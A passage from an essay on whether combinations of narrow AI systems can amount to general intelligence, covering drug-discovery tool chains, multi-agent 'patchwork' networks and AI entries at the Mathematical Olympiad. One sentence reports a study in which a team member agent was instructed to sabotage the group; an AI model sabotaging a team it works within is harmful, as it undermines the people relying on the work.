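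McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, offers Kilov a better defence. He argues that nobody would need to write the replies by hand, because if scientists had a working computer model of a human mind, another program could convert it into an enormous table that gives the same answers. The table might then deserve to be credited with whatever mental states we were willing to grant the model. McDermott also thinks people misjudge the case because they look at the trivial lookup program and ignore the table. Similarly, the simple program that hands out requests in an archipelago could be a poor guide to the collection as a whole.

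This defence weakens the strong claim. If McDermott's table is intelligent, that is because it came from a system that was already intelligent. An archipelago could likewise inherit general intelligence if developers derived its modules from a general model, but that model would have to exist first.

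## Drug discovery: specialised models joined by people

Developing a medicine takes many skills, and researchers have built narrow AI systems for a good number of them. These systems mostly don't exchange anything directly. Instead, a scientist interprets one system's output and uses it to prepare the input for the next. Drug discovery is therefore a fairly clear case of systems linked by people, and it has a strict test of success, because a drug has to help patients in a controlled trial.

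### From a disease to a medicine

Drug discovery usually starts with a target, a protein that seems to play a part in a disease and that a drug could block or activate. The company Insilico Medicine has software that looks for targets. The software analysed several kinds of molecular data from the tissue of patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and picked out a protein called TNIK, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*.

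Chemists then want to know the target's shape, because a drug has to fit some part of it. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids, the chemical units that make it up. It was trained on structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. It also compares related proteins from many species, because positions in the sequence that tend to change together during evolution are often close together in the folded protein. AlphaFold produces a set of atomic positions, which don't show whether blocking the protein would help anybody.

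Other programs design molecules to fit the target. Chai Discovery, an American company, sells models that do this and has a partnership with the drugmaker GSK. Chai Discovery (2026) reports that GSK chose the targets, Chai's models designed molecules for them, and GSK's staff then tested the designs in their own laboratories.

A molecule that fits may still be poisonous. ProTox, a free web tool from the Charité hospital in Berlin, uses a compound's chemical structure to estimate toxic effects, such as whether it is likely to damage the liver. Chemists can use such predictions to drop or alter molecules before anyone makes them. Researchers then test the molecules in cells and animals, and send any that do badly back to the designers.

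Human trials come in three phases. Phase I is small and mainly checks safety, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it on the larger number of patients that regulators require. Finding enough patients is often difficult. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* cites a finding that a quarter of cancer trials failed to enrol enough people for a statistically sound result. TrialGPT, a research system from the US National Institutes of Health, compares a patient's records with the entry rules of many trials. It runs on a general language model, so it is a specialised agent and not a separately trained specialist. Another system helps pathologists score liver biopsies during trials. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) qualified this system in December 2025, making it the first AI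 tool to get that status.

Specialised models cover the steps of drug discovery quite well, but humans do nearly all the combining. People choose the disease, judge whether a suggested target is plausible, pick which molecules to make and decide when to give up.

### How far the drugs have got

Researchers use AlphaFold widely, but its effect on medicines is hard to measure. *The Platform that Changed Pharma* (2026), an unsigned page about the industry, reports more than 43,000 citations of AlphaFold 2. Even if that figure is accurate, a paper can cite AlphaFold without helping to develop a drug.

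As of October 2026, no AI-discovered drug has full FDA approval, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), a company that sells AI services to drugmakers. Which drug has come closest depends on what we count as AI-designed.

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is the furthest along of the drugs sometimes called AI-discovered. Two Phase III trials tested it on about 1,800 people. After 16 weeks, roughly 70% of those taking it had clear or almost clear skin, compared with about 12% on placebo and 31% on an older pill, apremilast (HealthDay, *AAD*, 2026). The FDA has accepted the application for priority review (HCPLive, *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?*, 2026). But IntuitionLabs leaves zasocitinib out and names rentosertib, Insilico's drug for lung scarring, as the most advanced AI-discovered drug, although rentosertib has only just entered Phase III.

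There is a strong case for calling rentosertib AI-discovered, since Insilico's software both proposed its target, TNIK, and designed the molecule. *Redefining drug discovery* describes its Phase IIa trial, which enrolled 71 patients at 21 Chinese sites. Patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost an average of 20.3. These results are encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 people. Phase III dosing began in September 2026, with 320 patients planned at 47 sites, and the study should run until the end of 2029 (City News Service, *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part*, 2026).

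In a cancer treatment from Moderna and Merck, AI software chooses which features of each patient's tumour a personalised vaccine should target. The vaccine has succeeded in a Phase III melanoma trial. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, regard this more as decision-making for individual patients than as drug development in general. The software is still a narrow system that performs a useful task within a treatment people designed.

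There have been failures too. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a candidate for the nerve disease ALS, and it didn't get past an early trial, as Bilodeau (2026) notes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

### Success rates by phase

The most widely cited count of trial successes comes from Jayatunga and colleagues, who looked at the pipelines of more than 100 AI-focused biotech companies. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of 24 drugs succeeded in Phase I and 4 of 10 in Phase II. *Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction and Lead Optimization* gives historical success rates of 52% for Phase I and 28.9% for Phase II.

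| | AI-discovered drugs | Historical rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 21 of 24 (88%) | 52% |
| Phase II | 4 of 10 (40%) | 28.9% |

Ten drugs are too few to tell whether the 40% Phase II success rate is an improvement. If the true rate were still 28.9%, ten drugs would produce at least four successes about a third of the time. The historical rate is also uncertain. The data company PitchBook compares the same 40% with an industry average of 29%, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the historical average at about 40%, which would mean no improvement.

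The Phase I result is less likely to be luck, and *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation for it. Phase I mostly tests properties of the molecule, such as whether the body tolerates it, and the programs are good at designing molecules. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease.

Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, offer another explanation. They argue that most AI programmes chose well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems were less likely anyway. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that companies also apply the "AI-discovered" label inconsistently and supply much of the outcome data themselves.

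The research institute of IQVIA, a firm that runs clinical trials, addressed some of these problems in a newer comparison. It checked that each programme really used AI and compared it with programmes at similar small companies. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that the AI-enabled programmes had a Phase I success rate of 75%, well above that of their peers. In Phase II they did about as well as their peers, and too few had finished Phase III to analyse. Across the whole industry, success rates didn't change and development times grew longer, partly because trials took longer to enrol patients.

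So the specialised tools have probably improved the part of the work they were built for, without much visible effect on the whole.

### The arithmetic of weak links

A short formula makes that outcome less surprising. Suppose a tool speeds up a share *p* of the total time by a factor *s*. The rest of the work, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before, and the faster part now takes *p*/*s*. The whole process speeds up by

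1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If the tool handles a tenth of the work, doing it instantly speeds up the whole job by a factor of only 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If it makes half the work ten times faster, the factor is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.82. Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law.

*Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives 10–15 years for the full route to a drug and a median of 8.3 years for the clinical phase. If the full route takes 12.5 years, the work before the trials takes 4.2 years, about a third of the total. Insilico took about 18 months to get from a target to a refined molecule, roughly three times as fast as the typical 4–5 years reported in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*. If all the work before the trials sped up that much, the full route would take 9.7 years, making it about 1.29 times as fast, and even if that work took no time, the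 trials would still take 8.3 years.

The benefit of speed is limited, though, because most drugs fail. The chance of approval is the product of the success rates at each step, so improving one rate raises it in proportion. With the historical rates above, about 8.1% of the drugs that enter Phase I reach approval. Raising Phase I success to 88%, with later rates unchanged, would bring that to nearly 14%. Perfect success in Phase II alone would bring it to 28%. The most valuable tool would therefore be one that predicts whether a target matters in patients. But investment goes mainly to areas where the technology already works best, particularly molecule design, according to McKinsey findings reported in KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*.

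Economists use a related formula for tasks that can't easily replace one another. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti treat production as a combination of tasks and call the scarcest ones "weak links". How much the weak links hold back the rest depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, no amount of one task can fully replace another.

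With two equally weighted tasks, done in amounts *A* and *B*, output is

*Y* = (½*A*<sup>*r*</sup> + ½*B*<sup>*r*</sup>)<sup>1/*r*</sup>, where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 0.5, *r* is −1, and the formula becomes *Y* = 1 / (½/*A* + ½/*B*). If *A* is molecule design and *B* is clinical testing, and both start at 1, output is also 1. Making design ten times as productive raises output to 1.82, and even unlimited productivity in design would raise it only to 2. The time formula gives the same numbers for *p* = 0.5, because the two formulas are the same at this elasticity.

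The limit is very sensitive to σ. For two equal tasks, perfecting one multiplies output by at most 2<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>, which is 1.26 if σ is 0.25 and 16 if σ is 0.8. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) cites a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for how well capital and labour substitute in the US economy. Over that range, the limit rises from less than 2 to about 100. People who disagree about weak links may differ only in the value of σ they put into this formula.

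Those estimates cover capital and labour in general, so they are at best a loose guide to the steps of drug development. A low σ seems right for those steps, because a company can't make up for missing trials by designing more molecules. Better predictions might, however, let it run smaller trials or avoid some that would fail.

### Removing the weak links one by one

The formulas describe a fixed set of tools, but developers can keep adding to it. If a process has ten equally long steps and someone builds an instant tool for one step at a time, the first tool makes the process 1.11 times as fast. Five tools make it twice as fast, eight make it five times as fast, and nine make it ten times as fast. The ninth tool saves no more time than the first, but it doubles the speed because so little other work remains. If specialised AI develops this way, the modest results so far are weak evidence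 about what a nearly complete set of tools could do.

There is some historical support for this argument. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if no more tasks had been automated after 1950. Most of the benefit came from automating more tasks rather than improving machines at the tasks they already did. They mention AlphaFold as a specialised model that automates part of research, so in their framework it extends automation to another task.

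They accept that machines could eventually take over the weak links. In their most extreme scenario, where the whole economy improves like the computer industry, growth eventually explodes, but only around 2060, once the last weak links have been automated. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise argues that the large gains will come only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

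Critics mostly dispute the timing. The blog Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts that automation will arrive sooner and that economic growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which runaway growth can occur despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

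Clinical trials would be the next step in drug development for AI to take over, and some companies already simulate them. BioinvestGPT, a Danish start-up, gave Reuters its predictions for several high-profile trials before the results were known, and according to KSL it has been right about five of six. It correctly predicted that a muscular dystrophy drug from Novartis would fail, then wrongly predicted that the same company's heart drug would succeed. This record is promising but short, and someone tossing a coin would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time.

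The chemist and Nobel laureate Michael Levitt sees the same gap. He told an audience in Shanghai that there are good computer models of atoms and proteins but none of patients. Even so, he said he wouldn't be surprised if Phase III results became predictable within five years.

Even a good predictor would leave work that isn't prediction. Rentosertib's Phase III trial treats each patient for 52 weeks, which no program can speed up. The investor Bijan Salehizadeh told Primack and Rychlewski that he expects AI to help with statistics and paperwork, but not with the hard part of setting up a trial at hundreds of sites and enrolling patients. A predictor could replace a trial only if regulators agreed to accept its prediction instead, and that decision would involve law and trust as well as AI.

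Connecting the tools also takes time. If people spend a tenth of the total time deciding what to do next and moving results between them, perfect tools for everything else would make the process at most ten times as fast. Speeding it up further would require automating that work too, and a tool that could do it may not be narrow.

### How much credit belongs to the people

One way to divide the credit is by the income each task earns. In the economists' model, a task's share of income depends on how scarce it is. In the earlier two-task example, with σ at 0.5, if AI makes molecule design ten times as productive, design's share of income falls from a half to one eleventh, and the rest goes to clinical testing. By this measure, better tools shift more of the credit to whoever does the remaining work.

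That is a poor guide to where the intelligence is, though it may be a reasonable guide to wages. Scarcity can raise the price of anything, including laboratory space. Asking what happens when we remove something doesn't help much either, because the tools would produce no medicine without the scientists, but they would also produce none without electricity.

Only some of the work people do to connect these models requires much judgement. A simple script could download a structure from AlphaFold and open it in another program, but deciding that TNIK was worth years of work takes judgement. *Computer-aided drug discovery* reviews drug candidates in clinical trials that AI helped to find. It concludes that AI supported particular steps, such as ranking targets and improving molecules, while progress into trials relied on extensive chemistry, pharmacology and experiments. Jones similarly argues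 that in research generally, computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Ren Feng, Insilico's co-chief executive, told City News Service that a company buying a finished drug candidate judges the drug itself and doesn't care whether AI or people made it. A company that hires Insilico to start a new project, he said, assesses both the software and the scientists who use it. Feng has a commercial interest, but the distinction makes sense, because a company paying for future work needs to know that somebody will cope when the plan goes wrong.

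Rentosertib is therefore decent evidence for the weak claim, although the tools were connected by people who were already generally intelligent. It shows that specialised tools can make a team of experts faster. It provides little evidence of what the tools could do without the experts, which developers can find out only by having software do more of the connecting.

### Where software already joins the steps

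Insilico has joined two of the steps by using its software both to choose rentosertib's target and to design a molecule for it. This is still unusual. Most of the AI-enabled programmes that IQVIA studied used AI to design a molecule for a known target, and only a handful used it for both steps.

Isomorphic Labs, which belongs to Google's parent company, is trying to join steps inside one system. Its drug design engine, IsoDDE, combines several prediction tasks in a single architecture, according to Dubach's *AI can now design drugs in seconds*. It can model how a protein changes shape around a drug and find binding sites that are hidden until the protein moves. This is closer to one model trained on everything than to a set of tools that pass files to each other, although it covers only the chemistry of drug binding. Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 without having disclosed a drug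 candidate, according to BioSpace's *With tech backing, AI biotechs force biopharma into 'fail-fast' drug development*, so there are no trial results to judge it by.

A third approach uses a general-purpose model, instead of a scientist, to connect the tools. Anthropic has released Claude Science, a workbench for the life sciences. Generate Biomedicines (2026) says AI agents guided part of its research on engineered immune cells, but that work is preclinical and the claim is the company's own. When an agent moves results between tools, it can pass on a mistake that a chemist would have caught.

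None of these systems covers the whole route. SDD Wiki's *AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), a set of unsigned conference notes, says AI already works for jobs such as site selection and patient enrolment but hasn't delivered a continuous connection from target to clinic. If a general-purpose model eventually provides that connection, much of the credit that now belongs to the scientists would go to the model, and the specialised tools would be about as narrow as they are today.

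## Patchwork AGI: specialised agents that pass work to one another

In drug discovery, scientists do most of the connecting between AI systems. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider what might happen if software agents passed work to one another instead. Their patchwork hypothesis, published in December 2025 and since revised, is that general capability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general on its own. Drexler pictured developers building each service for a known purpose, whereas a patchwork could become general without anyone planning it, and perhaps without anyone noticing.

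The patchwork hypothesis starts from the uneven abilities of AI systems. A model may reason at PhD level about a hard problem and get an easy one wrong. Agents also have different tools and harnesses, so they tend to fail at different tasks, and each could do some of the tasks that others fail at.

At least one of these gaps has narrowed, and as single agents improve, a network has less to add. Tomašev and colleagues cite time horizons of under three hours for most models on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The research organisation METR now puts one model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026).

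### Four agents write a financial report

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the idea with a financial analysis that may be too much for any one agent.

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, splits up the job and asks Agent B for data.
2. Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
3. Agent C specialises in reading documents. It extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D can run code. It takes the figures and the market news and analyses the trends.
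5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

If we stop the messages, Agent B still finds the filings, but Agent C has nothing to read and Agent D has nothing to calculate. Together the agents have the skills for every step, but they produce no report. This is why Tomašev and colleagues call communication a "fundamental prerequisite". They expect that agents unable to communicate "would remain isolated systems". Their hypothesis supports only the weak claim.

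The network may not need a central Agent A. Agents might find each other in public directories and ask for help directly, or buy skills from one another in a market. But Tomašev and colleagues also think a better orchestrator could make a network general quite suddenly, by assigning tasks more cleverly to existing agents. The specialists themselves would not have improved, so testing them one at a time would show no change.

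### What the protocols do

Agents from different companies need a common format for their messages. Tomašev and colleagues name two such standards and suggest that the spread of standards like these could matter as much as improvements in the agents' skills.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects an AI application to tools and data. A tool's owner publishes a list of what the tool can do and what information it needs. The model picks an item from the list and sends a request in the agreed format, and the tool returns a result. The tool can be a narrow AI system, such as a program that predicts protein structures.

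Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent give work to another. Each agent has a "card" that describes its skills. Another agent can read the card, send a task, answer questions about the task and collect the finished work without seeing how the first agent operates. In the kitchenware firm, an orchestrator could use A2A to find a label-checking agent at another company and send it photographs of the pans.

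These protocols make it easier to pass work along, but they don't help an agent detect that the labels need checking. They also don't remove the cost of reorganising a business around agents. Tomašev and colleagues expect the network to stay sparse while that cost is high, and to grow very quickly if standards bring it close to zero.

### The case for cheap specialists

The economic argument is that the largest models are too expensive for most tasks. Businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough, so demand should produce many specialised agents, along with programs that send each request to a suitable agent. Tomašev and colleagues think specialists may keep a slight price advantage even if the largest models become much cheaper.

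*Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models, reports an estimate by Belcak and colleagues that running a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion. They also estimate that small models could handle 40–70% of the calls to large models in three agent systems.

If all those calls initially cost the same, the total bill would fall by 36% to 68%. Even free specialists couldn't save more than 70%, because the other calls would still go to the large model. These estimates support using specialists alongside a general model, but they don't show that a firm could do without the general model.

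Both large and small models are also getting cheaper. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. Suppose a task costs $1 with a large model and 5 cents with a small specialist. After two years, those prices would fall to about 6 cents and 0.3 cents. The ratio is unchanged, but the saving per task is much smaller, so a firm with a few thousand tasks might no longer bother to choose and test a specialist, while a firm with a billion tasks still would.

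### People in the network, and signs of arrival

Tomašev and colleagues accept that a patchwork may include people, and that this could make the idea trivial, since AI with human help can already do a great deal. They still count the network as AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives, coordinate the work and hire people only for narrow or physical jobs. An agent that pays someone to photograph pans would meet this condition, but a firm whose manager has to notice the labelling rule would not.

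Elsewhere, though, the paper describes AGI as a mature economy of agents in which people mainly orchestrate and verify. People in that economy would be doing the coordination that the paper's own test requires of the agents. The test seems the better guide because its result depends on who coordinates the work.

They expect no clear moment of arrival. The main sign they propose is that a network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. They also suggest tracking three things:

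- the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can complete
- how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities
- whether stable clusters of agents form that exchange a lot of information, which they call "intelligence cores"

If the change is gradual, they would watch these trends and not wait for the network to cross a threshold.

The main sign would disappear if one member became able to do everything alone, even though the network would be more capable than before. Heavy traffic is also ambiguous, since agents can exchange many messages and achieve very little. Evaluators also have to decide how much time and computing power each member gets before they can say that a task is beyond every member alone. A team of four that gets four attempts will often beat one agent that gets one, even if teamwork adds nothing.

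### Single agents against teams

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of extra computing. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, and gave all of them the same tools, instructions and overall computing budget.

In an independent team, the agents work alone and a program puts their outputs together without comparing them. A centralised team has an orchestrator, and a decentralised team debates until it agrees. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the agents talk to each other. The experiment used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 combinations. These are the average success rates for three of the arrangements:

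| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Debate scored slightly higher than a single agent on web research (35%) and office tasks (66%). The hybrid team scored highest of the teams at Minecraft, but only 35%. Averaged over every team and task, the relative change from using a team was close to zero.

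Teams did well at financial analysis because the work divides easily. One agent can read the news while others study the filings or the company's operations, and the orchestrator combines what they find. In Minecraft, by contrast, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object in three turns. In a team, one agent handled the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third did the only work that was needed.

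In these experiments, the independent teams are the closest to isolated systems. They did worst on average, at about 38%, compared with 45.5% for single agents. But in financial analysis, the kind of work Tomašev and colleagues used as their example, the independent teams achieved most of the gain without exchanging any messages. For work like this, agents can do a lot separately if something combines their results at the end.

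Kim and colleagues' most reliable result was that teams of agents usually stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks, though debate on office tasks was an exception. This fits Rohin Shah's view, from the discussion of Drexler's model, that structured sets of components do best on tasks still too hard for one system. The experiment used models from 2025 and earlier, so newer models may have passed the 45% mark on several of these tasks. Two of the task sets, fixing software and command-line work, had only 20 tasks each, so small differences there mean little.

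### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. These figures estimate the extra work that mistakes caused along the way, not the number of wrong final answers. The task failure rate rose only about 1.1- to 1.3-fold.

Teams in which an orchestrator or other agents reviewed the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while independent teams, which had no such review, made 4.6% more. Orchestrators were particularly good at catching when an agent had left out something already known. But hybrid teams, which had the most complicated communication rules, misunderstood messages or mixed up assignments in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams.

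A simple calculation shows why checking matters so much in a long chain. Suppose a job has ten steps, each succeeds 95% of the time, and any error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the whole job succeeds with probability

0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60

If a check after each step repairs half the errors, each step now succeeds 97.5% of the time, and the whole job succeeds with probability

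0.975<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.78

If the checks repair only 22.7% of the errors, the result is about 67%. Checkers that are copies of the same model may repair fewer, since they are likely to miss the same errors.

The same arithmetic applies to a single agent that works through ten steps, but a team can also fail when one agent hands work to the next. Suppose specialists raise the success rate of each step to 97%, but each of the nine hand-offs also succeeds only 97% of the time. The team then finishes the job 0.97<sup>19</sup>, or 56%, of the time, compared with 60% for a generalist that is less reliable at every step. To beat the generalist, the team would need each hand-off to succeed more than about 97.7% of the time.

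### Comparing like with like

Much of the published enthusiasm for teams comes from comparisons in which the team had more computing power. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies to see how teams compare with a single model that may also make several attempts. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a model that answered once. In 53 of these, the lead disappeared when the model could answer several times and take the most common answer. Teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than baselines with repeated attempts or a matched budget.

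One of the audited studies, by Choi and colleagues, shows how this happens. Single attempts were right 67.0% of the time, and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. The same five agents reached 74.7% when they voted on their first answers instead, so the debate lowered the group's accuracy even though it looked helpful compared with single attempts.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested single agents and teams on questions that required linking several facts. They gave both the same number of thinking tokens, the word fragments a model produces while reasoning. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39.0% and the best type of team averaged 38.0%. Teams led only at 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning.

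They explain this with a result from information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything a single agent can see, and *M* the messages that agents write on the basis of *C*. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the material it summarises. This favours a single agent that makes perfect use of what it sees. Real models lose track of facts in long or cluttered material, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when that happens.

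The inequality also assumes that one agent could see everything. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that messages add no information if every agent starts with the same evidence, and gives an example in which the agents start with different evidence and messages help. Three agents each see a different coin, and the group must say whether the number of heads is odd. Seeing one or two of the coins reveals nothing about the answer. If the agents guess alone and then vote, the group is right half the time, but it is always right if each agent reports its coin to the others.

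Real agents may still fail when the evidence is split among them. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, each agent held part of the evidence needed to choose among four options. The agents debated but didn't combine the evidence properly, and the team did worse than random guessing.

### Are the specialists really special?

We can learn little about narrow systems from most of these experiments, because the teams consist of general models. Pappu, El and colleagues observe in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) that most research on teams gives different roles to copies of one model. The main experiments by Kim and colleagues also have this limitation.

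Giving an agent a role may change very little. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) reports that calling an agent an expert did not improve performance over giving it no role, but giving it an expert's procedure did. In *At Equal Inference Cost*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) built a team of a planner, an executor and a critic from one small model. The team completed 76.9% of 134 simulated household tasks and a single agent completed 75.4%, a difference of two tasks. The team made 1.8 times as many calls to the model, and the critic never changed the executor's decision.

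In *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026) combined models that really were different. They tested 23 models, including four science specialists, on hard science questions. Adding models to a pool increased the share of questions that at least one model answered correctly. Yet the pool's actual score nearly always fell because the system got worse at finding the right answers, whether a program chose a model in advance, the models voted or another model judged their answers.

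The physics and chemistry specialists, both built from the same small general model, also did poorly, performing worse than the standard general version even in their own subjects. A model labelled a specialist therefore isn't necessarily better in its field. But small modified language models are a poor stand-in for a system like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, something ordinary language models don't do.

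Groups can also fail to use an expert they have identified. Pappu and colleagues let four different models discuss problems freely for four rounds and then vote. On standard tests, the groups fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member. Telling them which member was the expert didn't solve the problem, because they tended to compromise between expert and non-expert opinions. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is. Because the groups compromised, a member instructed to sabotage them did little damage.

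Some evidence favours mixed teams. In *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined general language models with specialist medical models, and the combination did better on three clinical tasks than either kind alone. This is closer to the patchwork hypothesis than a team of copies of one model, because the specialists could analyse particular kinds of medical data. In *AgentFugue* (2026), four different models shared their reasoning through a common hub, and all four improved, the weaker ones most. The comparison was with each model working alone, so extra computing may explain some of the gain.

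### Growing the network

A patchwork with the range of an AGI would probably need far more than four agents, and coordination gets expensive as teams grow. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of turns a team of *n* agents takes:

*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)<sup>1.724</sup>

It predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, compared with an average of 7.2 for a single agent. With a fixed budget, each agent soon has little left for its own work. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes a similar pattern in teams that build software, where the number of tokens per agent was lowest at about eight agents and then rose.

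Tomašev and colleagues are more optimistic about large networks. Software agents can exchange information much faster than people, and one coordinator could in principle deal with every agent directly, without layers of managers. Kim and colleagues add that models might one day share their internal representations instead of writing messages, which could considerably change the resources needed for coordination. A large network would also probably not use every agent on every task. If a job needs only four agents and they can find each other, the resources it takes depend on those four and the search, and the rest of the network adds little.

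Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. But the agents in that scenario are already general, so it wouldn't show that narrow agents can become general by working together.

### Who does the general part?

Agent A's task required knowing that a financial report needs figures, trends and market news, and how to use them. Ngo said that the overseer in Drexler's model needs a broad understanding of the world, and a critic can say the same of Agent A. If Agent A is a general model, the specialists may only have made its work cheaper or more accurate.

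*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) provides some evidence for the critic's view. It compares models working alone with models that create their own teams of specialists. The largest model did better with a team in five of six comparisons and equally well in the other. One of the smallest did worse with a team in all six. The smaller models often struggled to invent useful specialists and write clear instructions for them, so dividing up the work seems to require a fairly capable model.

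The orchestrator can be weaker than the agents it directs. Kim and colleagues found that, on web research, strong workers with a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers with a strong one, for all three companies' models. This counts against giving the orchestrator most of the credit, but even the weak orchestrators were general language models, as were the workers.

Another reply is that assigning work may itself be a narrow skill. *Exstill* mentions an 8-billion-parameter model, trained to choose among more than ten thousand tools, that outperformed a 402-billion-parameter model on a test of tool use. But such a model wouldn't have solved the kitchenware firm's problem, because nobody had asked for the labels to be checked.

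Without an orchestrator, each agent would have to recognise when a job exceeded its abilities, work out what kind of help it needed and defer to the agent that could provide it. The groups that Pappu and colleagues studied were bad at deferring to the expert, even when the expert had been identified.

A more direct test would keep agents B, C and D, replace Agent A with a fixed program, and use reports of a kind the network's designers hadn't planned for. B, C and D would have to be separately trained specialists, because general models might make up for what the program lacked.

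## Mathematics competitions: specialised provers and general models

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) comes close to a direct test of separately trained specialist systems. Google DeepMind tried two on its problems in 2024, and general models have attempted the contest every year since. The IMO is an annual competition in which school students write full proofs for six problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42.

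This scoring suits a collection of specialists well because no problem depends on the answer to another, so two systems can add up their points without exchanging anything. The total measures coverage, not the ability to combine work across problems. If general models overtake specialists even here, it can't be because the specialists failed to work together.

### Two specialists in 2024

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. Two mathematicians marked the solutions, one of whom chaired the committee that had selected the problems. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem in the contest, which only five students solved.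 AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Alone, AlphaProof would have scored 21 points and AlphaGeometry 2 would have scored 7.

AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. It combines a language model with AlphaZero, a learning method that Google DeepMind earlier used for chess and Go. The system searches through possible proof steps, and the language model trains on each proof that Lean verifies. People have written relatively few proofs in Lean, so the developers used Gemini, Google's general model, to translate about a million ordinary problems into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the resulting training set at 80 million formal problems. During the contest, AlphaProof also trained on variations of the problem it was trying to solve.

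Geometry usually needs a completely different approach, as Scientific American explained. AlphaGeometry 2 has a language model that suggests extra points and lines, and a symbolic engine that uses fixed rules to work out what follows from them. For the 2024 problem, it added one point, which created many pairs of similar triangles, and finished the proof in 19 seconds.

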